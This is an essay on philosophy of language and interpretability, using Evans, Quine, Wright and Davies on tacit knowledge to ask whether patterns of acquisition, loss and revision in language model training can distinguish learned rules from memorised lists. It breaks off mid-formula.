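# What the ways a language model gains, loses and extends its abilities reveal about what it has learned

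## Why behaviour does not settle what a model has learned

A language model is a computer program that estimates the next word in a text. Developers produce one by training a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic operations, to make this prediction on billions or trillions of words. The trained network can also translate, add, name the capital of a country or turn a singular into a plural, though nobody wrote a program for any of these tasks. The developers know what text the network was trained on and can see its answers, but this doesn't establish what it has learned that produces them.

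A claim about what a model has learned is an *account of competence*. One account of a model's arithmetic is that it has learned a procedure for carrying digits, and another is that it has memorized many sums. Linguists and philosophers argued over such accounts of human speakers decades before language models existed. Some proposed that when two accounts explain a finished ability equally well, the way the ability develops, extends to new cases and breaks down can decide between them. Researchers can now test this proposal on language models, because they can stop or repeat a model's training and copy or damage the model itself.

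### A rule and a list

A machine that accepts a single digit, from 0 to 9, and prints its double might multiply by two, or it might look the answer up in a table of ten entries (0 gives 0, 1 gives 2, and so on up to 9 gives 18). The first explanation is a *rule account*, in which one stored rule covers many cases, and the second is a *list account*, in which each case has its own entry. Both accounts predict the same output for all ten digits, so testing every digit would not show which is correct.

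Suppose instead that an investigator has pressed only 2, 3 and 7, and somebody proposes that the machine holds a table with just those three entries. That account fits the results so far, but pressing 5 will refute it. It agreed with the multiplying account only because the investigator had tried so few keys. The ten-entry table, however, is *extensionally equivalent* to the multiplying account, meaning that both predict the same output for every possible input, so no test of the finished machine's outputs can separate them. This equivalence depends on which inputs the machine accepts. If it had a keyboard that took two digits, pressing 12 would refute the ten-entry table.

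These situations are easy to confuse. A good test score doesn't show that a model has learned the rule, because a list of answers could have earned the same score. But a tie between rule and list on the inputs tried isn't a tie on all inputs, so it would also be wrong to conclude that no behavioural test could ever distinguish them. For a language model taken whole, testing other inputs could nearly always break the tie. Pythia, an older family of models, reads at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, according to *Introducing Olmicro*, a November 2026 announcement from the American research institute Ai2. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the number of possible full-length inputs has more than 9,600 digits. Nobody will test more than a tiny fraction of these, and no network could store an answer to each.

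But list accounts usually concern a single ability, where the number of possible inputs is small. There are 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers between 0 and 99. A network with billions of parameters has room to store all the answers, and a tester can check them in an afternoon. For any ability with a limited set of inputs, there is always a list that matches the system's behaviour exactly, since one can write down its output for each input, errors included. If the tester then tries three-digit sums and the model fails, this need not mean that it was using a list for the shorter ones. A person who has mastered long multiplication will still lose track when multiplying eight-digit numbers in their head, and no one infers that they had memorised the shorter problems.

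### Competence, performance and the Danish schoolboys

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a distinction that applies here, between *competence*, the speaker's knowledge of the language, and *performance*, the actual use of language in concrete situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker with no memory limits, lapses of attention or slips of the tongue. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and both the linguist and the child learning the language have to work out the underlying system of rules from it. Chomsky called an explicit statement of such a system a generative grammar. It assigns each sentence a structure that shows how its parts group together. On this view, speakers need not be aware of the rules, and what they report about them may be mistaken. Likewise, a theory of vision is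 meant to explain what people see, and their opinions about how they see are not decisive.

The distinction between competence and performance also applies to language models. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed 91 small tasks through the training of several models and counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the expected one. This kind of scoring can mark a model wrong when it carries out the operation but gives the result in an unexpected form. A wrong answer is therefore rather weak evidence that a competence is missing, just as a right answer is weak evidence about which competence is present. However, if those who claim that a model has learned a rule can blame every failure on performance, their claim no longer predicts anything. They need to specify beforehand which limits on performance should produce which errors.

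The American philosopher W. V. Quine, in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970, reprinted 1972), raised a problem that remains even when performance is flawless. He imagined two grammars of English, one in the old Latin style and one by the Danish linguist Jespersen, under which exactly the same infinite set of sentences is well formed. Boys at one Danish school learn English by the first grammar and boys at another by the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* the speech of all the boys, because both describe it correctly. Each grammar *guides* only half of them, because guiding is causal, and for Quine a rule guides a speaker only if the speaker knows it and can state it. Native speakers of English fit both grammars but are guided by neither. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* makes the same point with a cyclist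 rounding a corner, whose movements are correctly described by equations of physics that she doesn't need to know.

Chomsky wanted something in between, rules that guide speakers who cannot state them, which philosophers call tacit knowledge. Quine objected that nobody had explained what would count as evidence for it. He granted that speakers have not learned each sentence separately, since their repertoire is infinite. Chomsky's doctrine adds that speakers unconsciously prefer one system of rules over another that yields the same sentences. If every such rival were hopelessly complicated, this addition would make no difference, and grammarians could go on choosing the simplest system that works. It matters only where the rivals are about equally manageable. Quine thought there would be such cases, because mathematicians often find different sets of axioms for the same theorems. Speakers'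 verdicts on sentences cannot decide between the systems in these cases. For example, one grammar might divide a phrase ABC into AB and C, and another into A and BC. Quine argued that asking speakers which division is the real one would not help, because the investigators do not yet know what their own question means.

Asking a language model how it adds doesn't settle the matter either, since its explanation is another output, which the network may have learned to produce from people's descriptions of how they add. In one respect, the problem is harder for models than the one Quine described. He could dismiss the list account of English because English has no longest sentence. There are only finitely many two-digit sums, so for abilities of that size a list remains a serious competitor to the various rules.

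Quine did not declare the question meaningless, but he asked that any claim about implicit guidance connect with "dispositions to behave in observable ways in observable circumstances", and that these go beyond judging sentences well formed. He suggested looking at which transformations or inferences speakers are willing to make. His parable also leaves open a possibility he did not pursue there, that the boys, who sound alike by the end of the course, may sound different halfway through. If a boy in each school missed a week, the two would probably make different mistakes, because the chapters of the Latin-style grammar and of Jespersen's cover different stretches of English. An illness that erased a single rule in each boy would also disrupt different sentences.

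An observer can record how speech changes with teaching or breaks down after an injury, so these changes are also behaviour, observed over time. Systems that are extensionally equivalent in Quine's sense produce the same things once finished, but they may have come to do so in different ways and may respond differently to further teaching or damage. Evidence from learning and loss is therefore of the kind Quine asked for. It may still fail to pick out a single account. Someone who favours the list can always add a teacher who corrects many entries at once, which would make the list appear to learn as a rule does. But that teacher is an extra assumption, and we can ask whether anything else supports it.

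### How a language model learns

For a neural network the idea takes a precise form, because engineers know the procedure by which it changes. A network's *weights* are the numbers that it multiplies and adds to get from an input to an output. The input is a sequence of tokens and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. The *loss* measures how poor the prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the N tokens of the text:

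L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

Here θ stands for all the weights. If the next word is "Paris" and the network assigned it a probability of 0.25, the loss at that point is about 1.39. With a probability of 0.5 the loss would be about 0.69, and with a probability of 1 it would be zero.

Training lowers the loss by *gradient descent*. For each weight, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. These slopes together form the gradient, ∇L. Then every weight moves a small distance in the downhill direction:

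θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat the step many times, each time on a fresh batch of text, and they usually refine the formula in ways that do not matter here.

The doubling machine can be built in two ways, and a training step changes each differently. The rule machine has one weight, w, and its output for the digit x is w times x. The list machine has ten weights, one per digit, and its output for x is the weight for x. All weights start at 0, the loss is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer, and the learning rate η is 0.01. Each machine is then trained for one step on the digit 3, whose double is 6. In the rule machine, the slope is (0 − 6) × 3 = −18, so w moves from 0 to 0.18. In the list machine, the slope for the digit 3's weight is 0 − 6 = −6, so that weight moves from 0 to 0.06. The other nine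 weights did not affect the output, so their slopes are 0 and they do not change.

| | Output for 3 | Output for 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both machines, untrained | 0 | 0 |
| Rule machine, after one step on 3 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| List machine, after one step on 3 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Both machines, after long training on all ten digits | 6 | 10 |

The machines give the same answer to every input before training and, to any precision we train for, after it, but their answers differ during training. The rule machine's answer for 3 changes faster, but that means little because a larger learning rate would speed up the list machine just as well. Training on 3 also changes the rule machine's answer for 5, which no learning rate can make happen in the list machine.

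Real networks are much less tidy than this. They use many of the same weights for nearly everything, so training on one case is likely to change responses to others a little, even in a network that mostly memorises. The effect on other cases is therefore a matter of degree, and an experimenter has to show that the pattern of changes matches the proposed rule and is not just general disturbance.

Most experiments on language models interfere with this process or sample it. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Researchers can test a series of checkpoints and plot a *learning curve*, which shows performance against amount of training. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the text. Runs that differ only in their seeds can end up with different weights, and sometimes with different ways of reaching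 the same answers, so a finding from a single run may be an accident of that run. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A *lesion*, or ablation, is the deliberate removal or disabling of part of a network. For example, setting w to zero in the finished rule machine makes every answer wrong except the one for 0, while setting entry 3 to zero in the list machine makes only the answer for 3 wrong.

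### The models that researchers can watch

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it or damage it. Studying how it learned also requires checkpoints from during training and preferably the training text, and few developers publish these. Much of the research therefore uses a small number of model families. Pythia, from 2023, gave researchers several sizes of model with one training recipe and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 develops OLMo and, in *Olmo 3* (2025), its announcement of the third generation, offers what it calls the entire model flow, traceable back to the training data. LLM360 is an initiative to publish training details, checkpoints and intermediate results together. Liu and colleagues used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, OLMo models with 1 to 13 billion, and two LLM360 models with 7 billion, one trained mainly on computer code and the other on ordinary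 prose.

They sampled about twenty checkpoints per model over, at most, the first trillion tokens of training. They reported a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, though twenty evenly spaced checkpoints over a full trillion would be 50 billion apart. Changes between two neighbouring checkpoints look simultaneous, which limits claims about which came first. Ai2's newest model family, Olmicro, has more closely spaced checkpoints. Its five models, of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, have 1,707 checkpoints in total, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. The main stage of training for the smallest model takes about a day on one eight-processor machine, so a university group could repeat it with other random seeds or altered text.

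All of these are weak models by present standards. Ai2 notes that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Researchers therefore cannot use it to study how a model learns to pass such an exam. The most capable family with a published history is much newer. In December 2025, *K2-V2* (2025), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, claimed that its system was the strongest fully open model. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) describes a far larger successor, a family of six models with 0.9 to 375 billion weights and checkpoints from every stage of training. Four of the six were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, so researchers can compare models of different sizes with the text held constant.

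The gap between that family and the leading models is hard to put in one number. The firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. The largest K2 Horizon scored 47 on it at its release on 3 September 2026, 30 points above its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Later that month the firm replaced some of the tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the new version with 53, according to the announcement reproduced in the newsletter archive The Code. The apparent six-point gap is almost certainly too small, because the two scores come from different versions of the index and the same K2 model scores only 31 on a later Artificial Analysis page, *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, which doesn't name the version.

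Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic neither offer their models for download nor disclose the data and techniques behind them. Outsiders can therefore test the strongest models only as finished systems, and this behavioural evidence cannot distinguish between accounts of what a model has learned that predict the same behaviour. They can observe learning only in other networks, and the largest in the study by Liu and colleagues had 13 billion weights. Applying a finding from that study to GPT-6 Astra assumes that neither the difference in size nor the undisclosed differences in data and method change how the ability forms.

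## The argument from acquisition and loss

Quine had asked that claims about unstated rules be connected to something observable besides speakers' verdicts on sentences. The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a connection in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981; also in Bermúdez's 2006 anthology *Philosophy of Psychology*), a reply to the philosopher Crispin Wright about theories of meaning. A theory of meaning, in their sense, is a set of basic statements, called axioms, from which one can derive the condition under which each sentence of a language is true. People who build such theories want them to show how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts. Wright had asked what justifies this demand, since a theory that ignores the parts can still assign every sentence the right meaning. Saying that speakers implicitly know the theory doesn't justify the demand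 if this means only that their behaviour fits the theory, because their behaviour also fits every rival theory that assigns the same meanings to sentences.

### Three theories of a hundred sentences

Evans's example is a language with ten names, a to j, and ten predicates, F to O. The name a stands for John and b for Harry, while F means "is bald" and G means "is happy". Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. Fa, for example, means that John is bald. Evans deliberately kept the language finite so that its sentences could all be listed and the argument for structure could not depend on there being infinitely many of them.

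The simplest theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. One of them is "Fa is true if and only if John is bald", another gives the truth condition of Fb, and none covers a name or a predicate on its own. A more economical theory has 21 axioms. Ten cover the names ("a denotes John") and ten cover the predicates ("an object satisfies F if and only if it is bald"). The last is a combining axiom: a sentence made up of a name and a predicate is true if and only if the object that the name denotes satisfies the predicate. Together, the axioms for a and F and the combining axiom imply that Fa is true if and only if John is bald.

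Evans discussed only these two theories. Later writers added a third, with 20 axioms, which needs no combining axiom because each predicate's axiom includes the rule for combining it with a name. Its axiom for F, for example, is that a sentence coupling F with a name is true if and only if the object the name denotes is bald. The philosopher Martin Davies examined the difference between 21 axioms and 20 in *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory: Can a 5% Difference Matter?* (1987). All three theories give the same truth conditions for the same 100 sentences, so they are extensionally equivalent.

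### From axioms to causes

For Evans, to know a theory tacitly is to have a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. For the 100-axiom theory these are easy to state. The speaker has 100 dispositions, each of them a disposition to take one sentence as having one particular truth condition. The 21-axiom theory is harder, because people judge whole sentences and nobody ever displays an understanding of the name a alone. Evans therefore defined the dispositions for names and for predicates through one another. A speaker tacitly knows that a denotes John if and only if the speaker has a disposition that meets this condition:

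Suppose a speaker tacitly knows, for any predicate Φ and any property ψ, that an object satisfies Φ if and only if it is ψ. If the speaker then hears Φa, where a names John, they will judge that the utterance is true if and only if John is ψ.

The definition for a predicate has the same form, with names and predicates exchanging places.

Whether someone knows the theory then depends on what a disposition is. If a disposition were only a regularity in behaviour, anyone who understood all 100 sentences would count as knowing the 21-axiom theory, even someone who had memorised them one at a time. Evans wanted dispositions in what he called a full-blooded sense, in which ascribing one means claiming that a single state of the person helps to cause every episode of the behaviour. Ten lamps that always light together may share one switch, or each may have its own switch while somebody presses all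 ten. An observer of the lamps sees the same regularity in both cases, but it comes from a single switch only in the first.

The theories now amount to different claims about what is inside a speaker. Someone who tacitly knows the 100-axiom theory has 100 separate states, each causing one response. Someone who tacitly knows the 21-axiom theory has 20, one for each word. Each response depends on two of these states, and each state contributes to ten responses. Responses that share a state should appear together once that state forms and disappear together if it fails.

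Tacit knowledge is still not a kind of belief. Evans compared it with the state of a rat that avoids a food which once made it sick. A person who believes the food is poisonous can keep it from a friend, feed it to an enemy or take a little every day to build up resistance, while the rat can only refuse to eat it. Tacit knowledge of a language is similarly limited. Speakers use it only to speak and understand, and they needn't have the concepts, such as denotation, that a theorist uses to describe it. We can therefore apply the argument to a language model without first deciding whether the model believes anything.

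### Predictions about learning and loss

Suppose a learner has mastered the names a to e and the predicates F to J, which together make 25 sentences. A teacher then uses Ff and Gf, which contain the new name f, in circumstances that make their meaning plain. Evans asked which further sentences the learner will now understand. If there is one state per word, the learner already has the states for H, I and J, and the two lessons can establish the state for f. The learner should then understand only Hf, If and Jf, without having heard them. If each sentence has its own state, the learner should gain only the two sentences taught. A defender of the list may reply that lessons sometimes cause extra learning. But the 73 remaining sentences contain 62,196 different sets of three, and the defender has no reason to expect this set rather than one that contains Li or Mj.

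The way a speaker loses understanding provides similar evidence. Suppose a speaker stops understanding one sentence containing the name a, but still understands its predicate in sentences with other names. If the speaker stops understanding the other nine sentences containing a at the same time, the failure of a single state explains all ten losses. The 100-axiom theory doesn't explain why the speaker would lose the other nine along with the first. Evans thought this evidence was equally valuable whether the speaker had forgotten a word or suffered brain damage.

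He also mentioned perception. A speaker with a separate state for the name a has to hear Fa as containing a, which is more than hearing a sound that contains it. Psychologists had a test for this, in which people hear a click during a sentence and report when it came. Their mistakes are some evidence of where they hear the boundaries between the sentence's parts.

Evans thought the decisive evidence would be a causal explanation of comprehension, presumably in terms of the nervous system, which would show directly whether the same state is involved in understanding every sentence containing a. In the meantime, investigators can use the patterns of learning and loss. These patterns don't refute the 100-axiom theory, but they can count strongly against the claim that a speaker tacitly knows it. Evans wrote that a speaker's understanding of the unheard sentence Hf "just makes the ascription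 extremely implausible".

He also used learning to explain how people understand new sentences. He conceded that tacit knowledge, as he defined it, doesn't explain this, because saying that several abilities have a common explanation doesn't provide that explanation. An explanation of someone's grasp of Hf runs from the sentences the person has heard, through the states that hearing them could have produced, to the new sentence. The 21-axiom theory fits into such an explanation, since hearing H and f in other sentences could produce a state for each. The 100-axiom theory doesn't, because nothing in the learner's past accounts for an entry for a sentence the learner never heard.

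### Fifteen rules or 125 pronunciations

Davies also uses a more familiar ability, reading aloud, to make the argument in an encyclopedia entry on explicit, implicit and tacit knowledge. A reader faces three-letter strings with five possible letters in each position, which gives 125 strings. Either a set of fifteen rules, each linking a letter to a sound, or a store of 125 pronunciations could account for the reader's competence on every string.

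For example, suppose each string starts with B, D, F, G or H, has a vowel in the middle, and ends with K, L, M, N or P. The strings BAK, DEL, FIM, GON and HUP contain all fifteen letters. A learner who can match the letters in each string to their sounds could work out every rule from these five and then read the other 120 possible strings. A learner who only stores pronunciations could read just the five. If the five taught strings all began with B, however, even a learner who works out rules could not read strings beginning with D, F, G or H, so failing to read them would not be evidence that the learner had memorized a list.

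Suppose that the reader loses the rule for B. The 1 × 5 × 5 = 25 strings that begin with B become unreadable. If the reader also loses the rule for A, the 25 strings that contain A are affected, but five of these, BAK to BAP, begin with B and were already unreadable. The reader has then lost 25 + 25 − 5 = 45 strings and can still read the 80 that contain neither letter. Under the list account, each lost pronunciation removes only one string.

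A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly such a result favours one account over another. It is the probability of the result if one account is true, divided by its probability if the other is. Say that an injured reader can no longer read 25 strings and all of them begin with B. If the injury removed one rule, and each of the fifteen was equally exposed, the probability that it removed the rule for B is 1/15. If instead it removed 25 pronunciations independently of one another, every set of 25 was equally likely, and the number of such sets is

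125! / (25! × 100!) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶

Only one of them is the set of strings that begin with B. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.3 × 10²⁶ divided by 15, or about 8.7 × 10²⁴. Someone who initially thought the list was a million times more probable than the rules should now think the rules are more than 10¹⁸ times more probable than the list.

That number is suspiciously large, mostly because it assumes that the entries fail independently. The result rules out only a list whose entries fail one by one, regardless of spelling. A reader could also lose the 25 strings for reasons unrelated to how they store pronunciations. For example, a person who can no longer recognise the printed letter B will fail on exactly these strings, whether the pronunciations come from rules or from a list, and may still have all of that knowledge. This would be a failure of performance in Chomsky's sense. An examiner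 could check for it by naming the letters aloud and asking how the string sounds.

Real damage is also seldom so clean. Suppose that 15 of the 25 lost strings begin with B and the other ten are scattered. If losses were independent, 15 or more of the 25 would begin with B only about once in two million cases. The strict rule account gives this result a probability of zero, because removing a rule would remove all of its strings, and ten of the B strings survive. To explain the result, a defender of that account has to add that damage can weaken a rule without destroying it and that other faults can occur at random. As with appeals to limits on performance, these additions are reasonable if they are made before the results are known and include an estimate of how often a weakened rule fails.

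### A list that fails like a set of rules

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog In the Space of Reasons, describes a case, devised by Davies himself, that does more damage to Evans's argument. By assumption, a speaker of Evans's language has stored the 100-axiom theory. The 100 meanings sit in a ten-by-ten grid, with names along one side and predicates along the other. Each cell needs two nutrients to keep its memory alive, one supplied along its row and the other along its column. If the supply to the row for the name *a* stops, the speaker forgets all ten sentences that contain *a* and remembers the rest. Someone who had a single state for the name and lost it would forget the same sentences, but this speaker has stored only the list.

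In the reading example, the 125 pronunciations can likewise be arranged in a block five cells long, five wide and five deep, with fifteen supplies that each feed one layer of 25 cells. If one supply fails, and all are equally likely to fail, the probability that it is the one for B is 1/15. The rule account gave the same 25 losses the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between the rule and this list is 1. The losses therefore don't favor either account, although they were overwhelming evidence against the list with independent failures. Repeating the observation in a thousand patients wouldn't help, since the ratio would still be 1.

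Nobody has ever found such a brain, which is a fair reason to think the nutrient-fed list improbable from the start. But this reason is separate from the pattern of loss, and its strength depends on what else we know about the system. In many systems, neighbouring items do share a supply. Similarly, if coffee spills on the first page of an alphabetical list, the lost words will have the same initial letter.

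Learning is harder for such a list to imitate. The nutrients keep memories alive but don't create them, so a reader who had received only the five lessons would have five filled cells and 120 empty ones. To imitate learning, all 125 pronunciations would need to be in the cells beforehand, and a lesson would turn on the supply of nutrients. This could work for a creature born with the pronunciations already stored, but not when the teacher can choose B's sound, because the right pronunciations can't be in the cells before the teacher has chosen.

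Acquisition can also mislead when a learner works out the rules, uses them to fill in the whole table, and then forgets the rules and reads from the table. Strings would become readable to this person in groups, as they do for a rule learner. That pattern would correctly show how the person learned but give a false picture of what the person now uses. If supplies laid out like Davies's grid also fed the finished table, the later losses would look rule-like too. Evidence from acquisition and evidence from loss can therefore agree and both be misleading about the state in between.

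### Revision

According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Davies thought the grid's causal structure was not sensitive to the information it stores. The row supply for a would sustain its ten cells whatever information they held. He proposed looking at what happens when the speaker revises something. Suppose the speaker is told that a is now the name of Jim, and the only example given is the sentence Fa, which now means that Jim is bald. A speaker with one state for the name will change that state, and will then also take Ga to mean that Jim is happy, and so on through all ten sentences. In the grid, only the cell for Fa is rewritten, and nothing carries the new content to the other nine.

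The same test works for the reader, as when a teacher explains that in BAK the B sounds like a V.

| | Fifteen rules | List, separate failures | List, shared supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings readable after the five lessons | 125 | 5 | 5 |
| Strings lost when one rule, entry or supply fails | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Strings that change after the lesson on BAK | 25 | 1 | 1 |

The entries for the fifteen rules assume that the learner revises the rule. A rule user might instead keep the rule and treat BAK as an exception, as English speakers do with "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint". So a change to one string is only weak evidence that the learner has a list, but if one lesson changes 25 strings, that is strong evidence that something connects them.

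Davies also used revision to distinguish the theory with 21 axioms from the one with 20. Losing a word has the same effect under both theories, and so does learning one, because a single sentence with a new predicate gives the learner enough to use it with every familiar name. Suppose, though, that speakers learn that Fa now means that John is not bald and that Gb now means that Harry is not happy. Someone with a separate state for combining names and predicates could revise that state alone, so that the other 98 sentences would also deny what they used to assert. Someone whose competence has the structure of the 20-axiom theory has no such state and would revise F and G, which changes the other 18 sentences that contain F or G and leaves the remaining 80 alone. If the change spreads to the predicates H, I and J, the separate combining state is the better explanation. If it stops at F and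 G, the result is less informative, because a speaker with the combining state might have preferred to revise the two predicates.

The blog post expresses doubt that revision settles the question. Evans had already required the right sort of theory to match the right sort of causal structure, and revision only makes that match closer, so the nutrient story may have a counterpart for revision too. The post also says that Davies did not fully explain what makes a system informational rather than merely causal.

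A counterpart is easy to construct by adding a clerk who maintains the grid. Whenever someone rewrites the cell for Fa, the clerk compares the old entry with the new one, sees that Jim has replaced John, and makes the same replacement in the other nine cells of the row. The speaker still answers every question by reading one cell, but revisions now spread exactly as they would with a single state for the name.

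This imitation requires more than the one with nutrients. A nutrient can act regardless of a cell's contents, whereas the clerk must recognise which sentences contain the name a and which part of each meaning belongs to it. The clerk therefore treats a as a unit with its own meaning, which is the structure the list was supposed to lack. It is right to infer from revision that this structure exists somewhere in the system. But Evans's definition calls for a state that helps to cause each response, and the clerk does nothing while the speaker listens and answers. Revision alone can't distinguish a rule that produces the answers from one that only maintains the table.

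An investigator could tell them apart by removing the clerk. If the answers stay the same but revisions stop spreading, the rule was used only for maintenance. The investigator could also ask about Ga immediately after the lesson on Fa, before the clerk has had time to reach it. Either test would be hard to carry out on a person. A neural network is easier to test because engineers wrote its updating procedure. Plain gradient descent changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affected the answer, which leaves little room for a clerk who works only between answers.

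### Wright's objections

Wright (1986) returned to the question in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, five years after Evans's paper. He accepted that data on acquisition and loss would be highly significant, but objected that they don't favour the 21-axiom theory. The 100 axioms also fit all of Evans's evidence if one adds hypotheses about causes, for example that a single state of the nervous system is involved in understanding every sentence with the name *a*. These hypotheses aren't about meaning or what *a* denotes, so Wright saw no reason to bring meaning or denotation into the axioms.

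The nutrient-fed grid makes this a strong objection. A single physical state, the supply to the row, is involved in the speaker's understanding of every sentence with a, but it would be absurd to describe the supply as knowing who a is. A common cause is therefore not enough to justify ascribing a rule. But anyone who accepts Wright's combination has given up the pure list, on which each case stands alone. The remaining disagreement is over how to describe the shared state. Revision bears on that, because if news about Jim enters the state through one sentence and carries over to nine others, "denotes Jim" is a natural description of what the state does.

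Wright also noticed that the theory has 21 axioms, but Evans assigned only twenty states to someone who knows it. No state corresponds to the combining axiom. A speaker who has the dispositions Evans described for every name and predicate needs no further disposition to respond correctly to their combinations. But nobody can derive any truth condition from the theory without the combining axiom. Wright concluded that Evans had not given a satisfactory interpretation of the axioms.

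This seems right as a criticism of the paper, but it doesn't undermine the method. We would expect twenty states in a speaker whose competence has the structure of the 20-axiom theory, where the instruction for combining belongs to the predicates. Evans may have described the states for one theory while writing down the axioms of another. The reading example has a similar gap, because fifteen letter-sound rules don't include the instruction to utter the sounds from left to right. We therefore need further evidence, such as the revision that reverses every coupling at once, to tell whether a speaker or reader has a separate state for combining.

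Wright also worried that Evans's account was circular, because it explained knowledge of names in terms of knowledge of predicates, and knowledge of predicates in terms of knowledge of names. He granted that this reflects how we ordinarily think about understanding words, and that it might be harmless in an account that doesn't aim to introduce the concepts to a beginner. But he still wanted each disposition to have its own description, including what it is a disposition to do and when it will show itself. A standard way to meet this demand is to define all the states together. The claim is then that there are ten states of one sort and ten of another, that each of the 100 responses comes from one state of each sort, and that no two responses come from the same pair. This describes a pattern of causes that investigators can look for, and it doesn't presuppose that one already knows what understanding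 a name consists in.

Wright's last objection concerns what philosophers actually do. If Evans were right, people who construct theories of meaning should study how speakers learn and forget before deciding even what the grammatical categories are. Wright observed that they had mostly used no such data, and had instead adopted the logician Gottlob Frege's categories and relied on their own sense of what English sentences mean. He admitted that this might only show that the right view had had little influence in the field. For anyone who wants to know what a particular system has learned, the objection is a reason to collect the data.

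Wright also rejected Evans's view that a causal explanation in terms of the nervous system would settle the matter. He replied that evidence about learning and loss would itself determine which such explanation we accept. Wright has a point, because a scan or a wiring diagram doesn't come with labels. An investigator who finds a state that is active for every sentence containing "a" still has to show that the state is more than a food supply.

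### The mirror constraint

Davies's own requirement on theories of meaning, the *mirror constraint*, is that the way a theory derives its results should mirror the causal structure of the speaker. If a theorist uses the same axiom to derive the meanings of ten sentences, the speaker's understanding of those ten should have a common cause. Where the derivations have nothing in common, the causes should have nothing in common either. A theory can therefore fail the constraint even when all its results are correct.

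Wright preferred to compare speakers with homing pigeons, which find their way back from places they have never visited. To understand how, a theorist first designs a program that could turn what a pigeon senses into a direction of flight, which can be done without experiments. Empirical science then has to discover whether and how real pigeons embody the program. Wright thought a theory of meaning could serve as the program for speakers. He saw no reason why each axiom should match exactly one state of the nervous system, and he doubted that the states would need to be the bases of distinct dispositions. He presented this only as a possible improvement, and stressed that what it is for a system to embody information still needed to be clarified.

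Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, argued that this alternative presupposes the account of Evans and Davies and so cannot replace it. The case of a pigeon shows how it might. Two programs can send the bird in the same direction from every possible starting point. To claim that it embodies only one of them, a scientist needs some feature of the bird that matches the inner organisation of that program alone, and requiring that match is effectively a mirror constraint. Wright could loosen the constraint by allowing several states to jointly play the role of one axiom. But if he dropped it, every program with the right outputs would count as embodied, and his proposal would face the problem he had originally raised.

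Miller also defended the constraint against an objection from Wright. According to the blog post, Wright suggested that a theory that mirrors a speaker's causal structure may reflect only a sensitivity to syntax, the shapes and arrangement of words, and not to meaning. Miller answered that if the constraints on a good theory ensure that it yields the meanings of sentences, then it is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms state. This is a reasonable answer to the question of which theories count as theories of meaning. It helps less with a system whose inner states we are still trying to identify, because a state might respond to the letter a without carrying any information about John.

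The post proposes dropping the word "knowledge". Speakers needn't grasp the axioms, can't cite them as reasons and can't justify them, so on this view what Evans and Davies describe is not knowledge of any kind. Evans had already accepted most of these premises when he separated tacit knowledge from belief. The dispute between the rule account and the list account remains without the word, because it is about how many causes lie behind a set of responses and what those causes carry.

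## Whether the argument applies to neural networks

The argument from acquisition and loss assumes that a system contains separable states that each serve many cases, like the state for the name a in Evans's example. Artificial neural networks may not contain such states. In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), Davies concluded that networks which spread their information over many units cannot have tacit knowledge of rules. ("Connectionist" is an older term for systems that compute with many simple linked units.) Language models also spread their information over many units, so if his reasoning extends to them, they have no single state for a name that a lesson could create or that damage could remove.

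### What Davies found missing

Davies set three conditions on tacit knowledge. The philosopher Céline Budding, in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), explains them with an imaginary network that completes prompts about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". *Semantic description* requires the inputs and outputs to stand for something, as words do. *Causal systematicity*, which is the mirror constraint applied to a machine, requires that when several input-output pairs share a pattern of meaning, the same component helps produce all the outputs. Every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, for example, should lead to "Paris" through the same mechanism. A network that had memorised each prompt separately would give the same answers but fail this condition.

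*Syntactic structure*, in a sense unrelated to grammar, requires that inputs which belong together share a physical property that sends them to the common component, much as all the keys to one lock share a pattern of notches. Davies thought that networks fail this requirement. In a network with *distributed representation*, a word corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with the context. The pattern for "coffee" is different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Because no single pattern is common to all inputs about coffee, nothing guarantees that they engage the same component. Davies inferred that the network lacks the common cause that tacit knowledge requires.

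The philosopher Jürgen Schröder, in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (1998), objected that this criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. Both fail it because neither has a separate component for each rule, yet they seem very different systems.

A small calculation supports the objection. Take one output unit that multiplies each number in an input pattern by a weight and adds up the results, as the doubling machines did. A training step on the pattern x changes the unit's answer to another pattern x′ by

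change = η × error × (x · x′)

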